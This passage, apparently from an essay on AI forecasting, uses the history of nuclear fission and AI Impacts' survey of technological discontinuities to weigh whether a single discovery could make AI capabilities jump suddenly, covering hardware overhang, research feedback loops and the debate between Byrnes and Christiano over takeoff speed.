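In March and April 1939, experiments in Paris and New York gave values of ν between 2 and 3.5. The correct value is about 2.5, so at least 40% of the neutrons have to cause another fission for *k* to reach 1.

If a reaction starts with N₀ fissions, the number after *n* generations is

N = N₀ × kⁿ.

Small differences in *k* have enormous effects when *n* is large. This is what happens to a reaction that starts with a million fissions:

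| k | Fissions in the 1,000th generation | Total over all generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 43 | 100 million |
| 1.00 | 1 million | Grows steadily without limit |
| 1.01 | 21 billion | Grows ever faster without limit |

Raising *k* by 2% therefore makes the 1,000th generation nearly 500 million times larger. The two lower rows assume that the uranium never runs out and that nobody intervenes.

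In Chicago, Fermi built the first reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. Graphite slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235, the form that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. Making the pile bigger also helped, because a smaller share of the neutrons escaped through the surface. On 2 December 1942, *k* passed 1 and the reaction sustained itself.

The recorded value of *k* that day was about 1.0006. At that value, the number of fissions takes about 1,155 generations to double. The neutron count doubled roughly every two minutes, which left plenty of time to push the control rods back in. Growth was this slow because a small fraction of the neutrons, under 1%, come out seconds after the fission instead of at once. When *k* is only slightly above 1, the reaction can't grow without these late neutrons, so their delay limits how fast it grows.

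A bomb has to work very differently. If *k* were 2, a chain reaction starting from one fission could consume a kilogram of uranium-235 in about 80 generations, provided the uranium stayed together. The German physicist Siegfried Flügge calculated in June 1939 that the whole process would take less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

Physicists could also tell that they were approaching Fermi's threshold, whereas they had no such warning before the discovery of fission. When *k* is below 1, each starting fission leads to 1/(1 − k) fissions in total, including itself. That is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. By measuring this response as the pile grows, a physicist can estimate how much more material it needs to reach *k* = 1. Fermi and his team built dozens of experimental piles before the one that worked.

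### Nine years to a reactor, twelve to a bomb

The reactor started a little over nine years after Rutherford's speech, and the first bomb exploded in New Mexico in July 1945, almost twelve years after it. For more than five of those years, nobody could build either one because nobody had found an element that could sustain a chain reaction. The reactor came about four years after the discovery of fission, and the bomb about six and a half years after it.

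The later steps needed ideas as well as engineering. In early 1939 physicists thought that a bomb would need tons of uranium, or more uranium-235 than anyone could separate. Bohr said in April that making a bomb would take "the entire efforts of a country". Britain nearly abandoned its research. In the spring of 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough, which revived both the British work and a faltering American project. Researchers in California also discovered plutonium, which offered another route to a bomb because a reactor could produce it.

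Money and urgency mattered too. Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, and Einstein signed it on 2 August 1939. *The atomic bomb* (2026) says the government committee Roosevelt set up in response began with $6,000 for uranium and graphite. The bomb project eventually cost about $2 billion. Without the war, it would probably have taken much longer.

Calling this an overnight breakthrough therefore leaves out most of what happened. Szilard knew what sort of reaction to look for, but he didn't know whether one existed. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau also knew what to look for. When someone asked him in 1934 whether atomic energy was science fiction, he answered that a neutron reaction that released more neutrons would solve the problem.

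The comparable event in AI might be a researcher describing exactly what a continual-learning algorithm would have to do, without knowing how to write one. People have already worked out much of that description. It can be valuable, as Szilard's idea of a chain reaction was when it let him see at once what fission meant, but it doesn't give anybody a working system.

### The attempt to keep results secret

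The discovery of fission made Szilard's old worry about publication urgent, because German physicists could read the same journals. Around 1 February 1939 he asked Fermi, then at Columbia University, to help keep further results secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!" because he thought a chain reaction was too unlikely to justify giving up the scientific tradition of openness.

By March there was evidence that fission released neutrons, and Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, persuaded Fermi to reconsider. The researchers sent their papers to the *Physical Review* to establish the dates of their discoveries, but asked it to delay publication. The journal's editor, John Tate, agreed to the delay. So did several others at Columbia, a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, Bohr, and Cockcroft and Patrick Blackett in England.

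In Paris, Frédéric Joliot refused Szilard's plea, and his team submitted its own paper on the neutrons. When the Americans found out, their agreement collapsed. On 22 April *Nature* published a paper by Joliot, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski that reported 3.5 neutrons per fission.

Governments began to act within days. On 24 April two chemists in Hamburg, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, wrote to the German War Office about a possible explosive. On 26 April a British minister asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to get as much Belgian uranium as they could. A conference in Germany decided on 29 April to secure all the country's uranium, and the head of the conference banned exports of uranium compounds. When war broke out in September, Germany was the only major power with a military office devoted solely to fission.

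It's unclear how much time secrecy would have gained. Fission was already public, and laboratories in several countries could measure the neutrons themselves. The French paper also alerted Germany's enemies. But the episode shows that one capable group could defeat a voluntary agreement that almost everybody else supported. American physicists made self-censorship work only in mid-1940, after the war in Europe had begun. Szilard's patent had earlier stayed secret for years, but the secrecy protected very little. In his 1935 Nobel speech, Joliot predicted that scientists would learn to produce explosive nuclear chain reactions.

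### Threshold, jump or surprise?

People use this history to support three separate claims about AI, and evidence for one may not support the others.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligent AI, compares an AI that improves itself to a nuclear pile. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) explains that, in this comparison, adding intelligence might do little until it reached a critical level. After that, each improvement would lead to others, much faster than people could make them. The Chicago pile shows that a process can behave this way, but not whether AI research does. That depends on whether each improvement leads, on average, to at least one more of the same size. The reaction in the pile also grew slowly after it passed the threshold. Even if AI research has a threshold, the speed beyond it would depend on how far that average exceeded one and how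 long each generation of improvements took.

Grace wrote her essay to separate this threshold from the huge jump in explosive power that nuclear weapons brought. Readers who vaguely remember AI being compared to nuclear weapons may conclude that AI will advance just as suddenly. The jump came from the energy of each reaction rather than from the chain reaction, since ordinary explosives also rely on chain reactions. A fission releases about 200 million electron volts, while the most energetic chemical reactions release only a few electron volts, and weapon designers had no usable reaction in between.

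Grace considers whether the need for a critical mass might connect the two after all, since it could explain why nobody built weak nuclear weapons first. She rejects this because nobody knew that concentrating uranium mattered until after the discovery of fission. Even if weapons had improved gradually from then until 1945, they would still have made about a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. She sees no obvious counterpart in AI to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. A missing algorithm could conceivably create a similar gap, but the history of uranium gives no reason to expect one.

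Russell uses the story to make a more modest claim, that experts can be badly wrong about what somebody is about to discover, and the history supports this. The best evidence is the discovery of fission rather than the two days in 1933. Bohr said in 1936 that practical atomic energy seemed more remote the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that Einstein compared bombarding atoms to shooting in the dark at scarce birds. Szilard, who had more faith in a chain reaction than anyone, gave up on his patent the same month Hahn and Strassmann found the barium. When Robert Oppenheimer first heard about fission, he "proved" that it was impossible, then changed his mind a few hours later when he saw the measurements.

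The optimists were also wrong about how atomic energy would come about. Ernest Lawrence, who built particle accelerators in California, said in 1933 that it was "purely a matter of marksmanship", and that his laboratory would keep trying to hit the target more often. Badash and colleagues find that all the optimistic claims of the period relied on making known processes more efficient. No feasible improvement in aim would have made the lithium reaction a source of power, so fission passes the test for a conceptual breakthrough much more clearly than most advances in AI.

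This is still one case, and Russell chose it because the dismissal came just before the idea, so it can't show how often confident experts are wrong. An expert's doubt also isn't a sign that a discovery is near. The case shows that the discovery was a surprise, but not that the bomb was. By February 1939, an American magazine was discussing whether fission could produce an explosion, more than six years before anyone set off an atomic bomb.

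## How often has one discovery made a technology jump?

Nuclear weapons are a single case, and people remember them because they were so sudden. To find out how common such jumps are, Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, spent several years looking for others. Their *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020) covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twelve contained at least one clear jump equal to a century or more of earlier progress. Ten events caused all of these jumps, and only two of the ten, nuclear weapons and a new superconductor, came directly from a discovery in basic science.

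### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the calculation:

1. Choose a measure, such as the speed of the fastest aircraft, and collect its records over time.
2. Decide what trend the earlier records followed, usually a straight line or an exponential curve.
3. Work out how many years the new advance would have taken at the earlier rate.
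4. Subtract the years that actually passed since the last record.

In symbols,

discontinuity = (progress since the last record ÷ earlier progress per year) − years since the last record.

Suppose a measure doubles every ten years, and a new device scores eight times as high as a rival that came out just before it. Eight times is three doublings, which would normally take 30 years, so this is a 30-year discontinuity. If the rival were five years old, the discontinuity would be 25 years, because five years of progress was already expected.

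The result depends heavily on step 2. Suppose the last two records were 50 and 100, set ten years apart. That could be exponential growth, doubling every ten years, or linear growth of 5 points a year. The new device scores 800, which is 700 points more than the rival, so it is 30 years ahead if growth is exponential and 140 years ahead if it is linear. AI Impacts leans towards exponential curves in doubtful cases.

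A real example is the *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship of the late 1850s. It weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, which put it around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of British warships, which AI Impacts used as a stand-in for ships in general, had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

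AI Impacts counts discontinuities of at least ten years and calls those of at least 100 years large. Because many old records are sparse or noisy, a researcher also judged whether each advance clearly broke with an established trend, and those that did are called "robust".

### What AI Impacts found

The researchers collected about 90 suggestions. They asked on Facebook and Quora, searched for images of graphs with abrupt changes, and offered between $50 and $500 for good examples, according to Discover. They then looked for measures that had usable data and that a suggested technology might have changed, which gave them 38 trends in 21 areas.

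| | At least 10 years | At least 100 years | At least 100 years and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one (of 38) | 20 | 15 | 12 |

These are the ten events in the last column:

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
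| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern*, late 1850s | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
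| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Some famous inventions are missing from the list of ten. The researchers found no discontinuity from penicillin in American syphilis deaths, and Eli Whitney's cotton gin was probably only 10 to 25 years ahead of the previous trend. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) expects more careful work to correct many details, but would be surprised if it changed more than three entries on the list.

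### Nuclear weapons jumped in power but not in value for money

The usual measure of an explosive's power is how many kilograms of TNT match one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from roughly 0.5 to 2 on this scale, doubling about once every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500, or roughly 2,250 times the old record. That is about 11 doublings, a jump equal to about 5,600 years of progress at the earlier rate.

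AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates the jump at around 7,000 years using its full data, and at more than 3,000 years using the other trends the researchers tried. If anything, these estimates are too low, because the researchers counted the whole weight of the nuclear bomb but only the weight of the explosive material in older weapons.

They also compared what the explosions cost, in 2014 dollars:

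| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| One more early atomic bomb | $16,800 |
| Average of the first nine atomic bombs, including development | $111,000 |

So the early bombs were, if anything, a more expensive way to produce an explosion. AI Impacts acknowledges that the evidence is weak. The figure of $16,800 relies on a pilot's remark, just before take-off, that his bomb had cost about $25 million. The prices for chemical explosives leave out casings and fuses, so finished conventional bombs may have cost much more. There was also no long price series from which to calculate a trend. Still, these figures show nothing like a jump of 7,000 years.

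Whether nuclear weapons were a sudden advance therefore depends on the measure. Their explosive power per kilogram mattered a great deal in 1945, because one aircraft could now destroy a city, but they did not make explosive power much cheaper. The value of the first telegraph cable also depended on the measure. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so it was a huge advance for short messages, but anything over about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

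### A new material, a cable and a missile

Superconductors are the clearest case of a jump that began with a surprising scientific result. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. Physicists found the first one in 1911, and it worked only below 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). The highest known superconducting temperature then rose by about 0.4 kelvin a year. In 1957 a new theory explained superconductivity, and physicists took it to mean that nothing could superconduct above about 30 kelvin.

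In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around 30 kelvin. AI Impacts calculated that this was only 26 years ahead of the trend, and most of the surprise was that a ceramic could superconduct at all. But other researchers then knew to try similar ceramics. One passed 90 kelvin the next year, which was the 140-year jump, and by 1988 the record was about 125.

The telegraph cables came from a large project rather than a single discovery. Telegraphs already worked on land, and the hard part was laying a working cable across an ocean. The 1858 cable failed after about a month, and the next success took eight more years, mostly because the project lacked support. Grace thinks fast transatlantic messages may have come years earlier because one businessman, Cyrus Field, led all five attempts and kept raising money.

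Steady progress in one measure caused a jump in another when the intercontinental missile arrived. Rockets had been flying further and faster for years, but they didn't count towards the speed record for carrying a weapon across the Atlantic until one could make the crossing. An unpowered projectile needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to travel that far, and the standing record, held by an aeroplane, was 288 knots, so the first rocket to cross had to break it by an enormous margin. Anyone comparing rockets with aeroplanes could have predicted this, as Grace points out, but it would have surprised somebody who watched only the Atlantic record.

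The 1919 flight was similar. Aeroplanes could already fly as fast as an ocean liner in 1903, but it took them 16 years to gain enough range.

### What the large cases have in common

In six of the ten cases, a new kind of technology overtook an older kind that had dominated. Cables and aeroplanes replaced ships, missiles replaced aeroplanes, fission replaced chemical reactions, and ceramics replaced metals. In the other four, somebody chose to build something much bigger or more extreme than anyone had before. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air when the previous known record was about one mile, but it was inaccurate and its shells carried little explosive. Germany built it mainly to frighten Parisians. A gun like that may have been possible for years before anybody thought it worth building.

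Jumps also tend to come with a lasting change of pace. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace concludes that we should expect further fast progress after a jump, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. One exception is the great pyramids, after which nobody built a taller structure for nearly four thousand years.

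### Why most technologies improve gradually

The general argument for gradual progress starts from the fact that a poor version of something is usually easier to build than a good one. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is its best-known defender in the AI debate. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains his view that people who can build something impressive could probably have built a slightly worse but still impressive version a little earlier.

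Competition is another reason to expect few jumps. If many groups are trying to improve the same thing, one of them will usually make each small improvement as soon as it is profitable. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* adds that developers will spend more to reach a more valuable improvement. Suppose a gun that fires at just over 500 metres a second were a hundred times as useful as one just below that speed. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach it. The speed of guns might jump, but buyers would pay far more for the faster gun, so value for money would hardly change.

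The data fit this quite well. AI Impacts counted 4.6 discontinuities per trend for features of products, such as the size of a ship, and only 0.7 for everything else. Six trends measured roughly how well a product did its main job, and none of them had a large discontinuity. Nuclear weapons also fit, if the cost estimates are even roughly right.

But the argument fails when a poor version is useless. An aeroplane with a range of 1,500 miles can't cross 1,600 miles of ocean, even though it is excellent for most purposes. There may also be no intermediate versions, as between chemical and nuclear energy. According to the figures in Grace's *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015), even the weakest nuclear source listed stores about 4,000 times as much energy per kilogram as hydrogen, the best chemical fuel.

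She also gives the critical mass a larger role than in her earlier essay, suggesting that it made weak nuclear weapons more or less impossible. A reader objected that the United States later built one with the power of only 10 tons of TNT. The reply was that this weapon was also small, so its power per kilogram was still comparable to other nuclear weapons.

The competition part of the argument fails when few people are competing. Nobody else was trying to fire shells 25 miles high, and few other shipbuilders wanted to build a ship five times too big for its market.

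### How far to trust the base rate

AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats its results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are. Of the 38 trends, 12 had a large, robust discontinuity, and the share among ordinary technologies is presumably much lower. The bound isn't strict, because the researchers studied some trends over short periods and about 50 of the suggestions they received were still unexamined or unfinished.

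On average, each of these trends had a large, robust discontinuity about once per thousand years, which gives a 2% chance of one in any 20 years. But these discontinuities also supplied about 14% of all the progress, and that figure is more relevant to whether a particular milestone, such as human-level AI, will arrive as part of a large jump. Even after a generous reduction for how AI Impacts chose the trends, that chance is far from negligible.

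First appearances are harder to handle, because when a measure goes from zero to something, the earlier rate of progress is zero and the formula gives an infinite discontinuity. AI Impacts leaves these cases out, since every new product would otherwise qualify. It argues that an important invention would also cause a jump in some broader, existing measure. For example, a machine that transformed the economy would cause a jump in people's ability to turn resources into profit. This is reasonable, but it only works if somebody kept good records of the broader measure, and AI Impacts accepts that it may have missed some cases.

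Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them look larger in slow fields than in fast ones. A chemical explosive twice as good as the previous best would have been about 500 years ahead of its trend. METR's time horizon for AI systems has recently doubled about every 89 days. At that rate, a ten-year discontinuity would take 41 doublings, or an improvement of about two trillion times. If the horizon went overnight from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, about a working year, AI Impacts' method would count that as a discontinuity of only 1.7 years. Most people would call that jump sudden, but it would be too small to appear in the totals. The rarity of large discontinuities is therefore little reassurance about a field already moving this fast.

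Bridges and guns may also be poor comparisons for AI. Most of the 38 trends concern physical objects, which take time and material to reproduce, while software can spread to many computers almost at once. AI Impacts replies that copying can amplify a jump but can't create one, because a slightly worse program is usually already running on the same computers. Only two of its trends involved AI: the ratings of chess programs and errors in image recognition. Neither had a ten-year discontinuity, but two trends are too few to draw much of a conclusion about the field.

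### AI Impacts' conclusion about AI

In February 2018, AI Impacts reviewed eleven arguments that AI is unusually likely to jump and found none convincing. It saw no good reason to think a large discontinuity is more likely in AI than the "extremely low base rate for all technologies" suggests. It also noted that many thinkers disagree and called the question open.

AI Impacts has since reworded that conclusion slightly without changing it, although its evidence has changed. In April 2020 Grace wrote that discontinuities were more common than she had previously thought, "though still not that common". AI Impacts updated its assessment of AI the next month and last edited the page in September 2023. The page still mentions only "around five" verified discontinuities of more than ten years, even though the full investigation found 63 events that caused them. "Extremely low" is a fair description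 of the chance in any one year, but it doesn't fit well with 14% of all progress.

AI Impacts says two things together would persuade it that human-level AI depends on one missing algorithm: strong reasons to think that intelligence is an unusually simple invention, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. Its own ten cases offer little support for the second, because all of them, except possibly the superconductor, were large and difficult feats of engineering.

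## Could one discovery make AI capability jump?

A single idea might have a much more sudden effect in software than in bridge building or shipbuilding. A laboratory can run a better algorithm on machines it already owns, and a better AI system can help with the research that produces the next one. People who expect a jump rely on four mechanisms, each with its own assumptions.

### Hardware overhang

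A large data centre takes years to build, but its owner can install a new program in minutes. A hardware overhang builds up when developers buy huge numbers of machines to run an inefficient method.

Suppose a new algorithm reaches the same ability with a hundredth of the compute. Running it on the same machines is like running the old algorithm on 100 times as many. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At fivefold, compute grows by a factor of 5ᵗ in *t* years, so the algorithm is worth

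5ᵗ = 100, which gives t = ln 100 / ln 5 = 4.61 / 1.61 ≈ 2.9 years

of growth. At fourfold, it is worth 3.3 years. Progress that normally takes about three years could then arrive in the weeks or months of a single training run.

That would be a shock, but it is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. At fivefold growth per year, a ten-year discontinuity would take an algorithm about 10 million times more efficient than the last one. The usual trend includes better algorithms as well as more machines. Genewein and colleagues estimate that cheaper chips, higher spending and better algorithms together multiply "effective compute" by about ten each year. At that rate, a 100-fold gain equals only two years of progress.

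Developers could also redirect computing power they already use. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A laboratory that was sure of a new method could stop its experiments and do one training run ten times as large, which is worth another 1.4 years.

All this assumes that the idea is nearly finished when it arrives. If developers need five years of tuning to get the full 100-fold gain, the gain averages only about 2.5-fold a year, so progress speeds up but doesn't jump. The mechanism also assumes that the new method is limited by compute. An algorithm for robots might still need data that nobody has collected.

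### The last missing part

Suppose a clerk takes ten hours to process a batch of warranty claims, and AI can do nine of those hours' work instantly. The clerk still needs an hour for the rest. The job is therefore at most ten times faster, however good the AI gets at its own share. If AI instantly does a share *p* of the work, then

maximum speed-up = 1 / (1 − p).

The remaining hour might all be one kind of work, such as judging unusual claims in light of earlier ones. A single idea that automated this work would then remove the limit. If the AI could then process the whole batch in a minute, the speed-up would rise from 10 times to 600 times, even though the share of automated work had risen only from 90% to 100%.

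Now suppose the remaining hour depends equally on five abilities, and each needs its own discovery:

| Discoveries made | Work left for the clerk | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 minutes | 10 |
| 1 | 48 minutes | 12.5 |
| 2 | 36 minutes | 17 |
| 3 | 24 minutes | 25 |
| 4 | 12 minutes | 50 |
| 5 | None | 600 |

The first discovery makes the job only 25% faster. A single idea causes a jump only if it is the last one needed or if it supplies all the missing abilities. If continual learning, world models and the discovery of useful actions are separate problems, solving the first of them should have a modest effect. Even if continual learning is the only ability missing for office work, solving it might not be enough for human-level AI, which as defined here also includes plumbing and nursing.

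The last part could also work poorly at first. If a new learning method handled half of the unusual claims in its first year and half of the rest in its second, the maximum speed-up would double each year, which is rapid growth but not a jump.

Checking can make the effect more abrupt. If a system can't flag its own mistakes, the clerk has to check every answer, which takes about as long when 1% are wrong as when 5% are. Once mistakes are rare enough for the company to stop checking, most of the remaining labour disappears at once. A steady improvement in reliability could therefore cause a sudden fall in demand for clerks without any discovery.

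### Feedback in AI research

Automating more of AI research could speed up the development of the AI systems that do it. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues quote him and disagree, because new ideas may become harder to find as quickly as machines improve at finding them.

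They model the process as a loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI makes research more productive, and more productive research finds better algorithms. With the amount of hardware and the number of researchers fixed, progress keeps accelerating if

r × e × c > 1.

- **r** is the return to research, meaning the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have both been tripling each year, so r ≈ 1.
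- **c** is the gain in capability from better algorithms. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and take c ≈ 6.5. In other words, making algorithms 1% more efficient raises the index by about 0.065 points.
- **e** is the gain in research productivity for each extra point on the index.

So *e* has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Reports from AI engineers suggest that it has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, which makes the product 1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6. The product works much like *k* in a nuclear pile. Below 1, the loop can't keep accelerating progress by itself, though it still amplifies progress from other sources. If the figures stayed the same, a product of 0.6 would eventually multiply the rate of that progress by 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5.

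The answer is very sensitive to *r*. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and using each of them in the same formula, with research effort still tripling, gives these thresholds:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Value of *e* needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

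On the last row, the present 9% would already be enough. But research effort may be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would make *r* lower and the threshold higher. In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The 9% is also rough, because it comes from engineers' own reports. Cunningham and colleagues say that *e* has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

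Even a feedback loop stronger than 1 might produce only a "growth spurt". Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. Total compute falls from 100 units to 50.5, which is less than a twofold gain. The other process still uses 50 of those units, so further work on the improved one can save at most 0.5. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, code that already gets 50% of a chip's maximum performance can become at most twice as fast.

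AI could also get much better at optimizing algorithms, where a program can check the result, without getting much better at other work in the economy. Genewein and colleagues similarly suggest self-improvement might stall if developers can't judge the results fast enough.

Dario Amodei is more optimistic about the loop, since he expects models to help build their successors until they reach human level. His view depends on *e* continuing to rise. A discovery could raise it, for example by giving AI good judgement about which experiments to run. Raising *e* from 9% to 16% would take the loop past the threshold in the central estimate. But nobody has measured how much a shortage of chips for experiments would slow the loop, and Cunningham and colleagues call one attempt to estimate this inconclusive.

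### Byrnes's simple algorithm

Steven Byrnes expects a much bigger jump and doesn't think it needs feedback. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack ("foom" is slang for AI suddenly becoming far more capable).

His evidence is the human brain. The instructions for building it fit into a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. He thinks the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is more or less one learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units. People used that algorithm to learn to farm, do science and run companies, none of which it evolved for. Nobody knows how it works, so he concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered. He guesses that human-level AI is probably 5 to 25 years away.

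Once someone finds the algorithm, he expects the rest to be quick:

- *Compute.* Training a human-level system from scratch would take roughly one gaming graphics card, and a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022.
- *Research.* It would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years to get from the first version that is clearly relevant to human-level AI to superintelligence. By his account, *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, assumes millions.
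- *Time.* The same step would take at most about two years, and might happen within a single training run.

The research estimate is so low because he thinks language models took an unusual route. They imitate human writing, which makes them useful early, but further progress gets harder near the limits of human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero did by playing against itself. It would look useless for a long time. By the time it could do valuable intellectual work, its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems and could make it larger, speed it up and run many copies.

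The brain shows that a general learner can run on very little power, but it is weaker evidence that people could perfect such a learner in 30 person-years. One commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a language model, but making language models as good as they are still took many years of research. The same commenter argued that developers could combine a new algorithm with imitation. Such combinations would probably be useful long before they were superhuman, which would make the change more gradual. Another commenter pointed out that neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one.

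In the same discussion, one commenter gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 advanced AI chips, or the equivalent, would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group had built powerful AI. He gave a 10% chance of a less extreme jump, worth at least two years of normal AI progress, before AI can fully automate AI research. He also thought that people working on AI safety underrate this possibility. These are one person's guesses, but he takes sudden jumps seriously even though he rejects Byrnes's scenario.

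### Christiano's case for gradual change

Paul Christiano argues that somebody usually builds a worse version first. Byrnes discusses how this applies to his own scenario, including the argument that AI is so profitable that someone would already have found a far better method if one existed.

Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential, but he gives a few examples, including wheels on suitcases and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. Neither is very convincing, because few people were competing to improve suitcases and the chain reaction had to wait for the discovery of fission. He is more convincing when he says that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might still have a short proof even though great effort has failed to find one.

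The other is that AI can have some advantages over people before it reaches human level. Developers can run a system fast, copy it and make it larger while it is still worse than a person in other ways. A thousand copies of a mediocre researcher could be valuable, so the world would start to change before any single system matched a person.

Byrnes replies that a gradual change needs some bottleneck that is slow to remove. The bottleneck has to let a system do impressive things but keep it from becoming superintelligent, even after hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one that would.

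One possible bottleneck is the time it takes to get results from the world. A system that learns from experience has to find out what happened, and the warranty company may not discover for weeks that a replaced compressor had been fine. Faster chips won't shorten that wait. Genewein and colleagues likewise point out that digital researchers would still have to wait for physical experiments. In mathematics and programming, results can arrive in seconds, so the jump Byrnes describes is more plausible there than in medicine or plumbing.

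The takeoff Christiano calls "gradual" would also be very fast by ordinary standards. In the version Byrnes cites, Christiano predicts that world output will double over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years is growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. The two men disagree mainly about whether this slower doubling will come first and provide a warning.

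One commenter counts the enormous investment in AI as evidence for Christiano, because it was predicted under the gradual view but not under the sudden one. He treats the investment as about twice as likely if the gradual view is right. That seems fair for AI as a whole, but Byrnes thinks the money is going into the wrong kind of system. If Byrnes is right, the investment is only weak evidence about how the next kind will arrive.

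### What happened with earlier advances

AlexNet is the best example in machine learning of a hardware overhang, in which an old idea can suddenly use hardware that already exists. It won an image-recognition contest in 2012 with an error rate of about 15%, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. Neural networks for recognizing images dated from the 1980s, but AlexNet's developers had over a million labelled photographs and trained it on two graphics cards that were already on sale for video games.

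Even so, AI Impacts found no sudden drop in image-recognition errors equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and later progress was less abrupt. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 over the next seven years. They also cite Grace's earlier review of fields such as chess, Go and physics simulation, where algorithms mostly improved in small steps and fairly smoothly over the years.

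For language models, a few ideas may have mattered much more. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which ideas were responsible. They trained small models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplied together, the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold reduction, but when the researchers combined the improvements, they measured only a 7.9-fold reduction.

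They then trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale:

| Comparison | How many times more compute the LSTM needs |
|---|---|
| Reaching an easy target in small experiments | 7.9 |
| Reaching a harder target in small experiments | 29 |
| At the compute typical of 2017 | 77 |
| At the compute typical of 2023, with an early type of transformer | 352 |

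The shift from Kaplan's to Hoffmann's balance between model size and amount of training text also helped more at larger scale, and contributed another factor of 3.7 by 2023. Smaller improvements bring the total factor to 3,360. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of this to the two large changes, using a logarithmic scale so that the factors can be added.

The figure for 2023 is a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights, and the researchers extended the trend to training runs of about 10²² FLOP. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTM. But when they varied the estimated difference in scaling by 25% in either direction, the two large changes still accounted for most of the gain. The researchers' results also don't explain all of the earlier estimate, which is 6.5 times higher than theirs. Better data and many small improvements could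 account for the rest.

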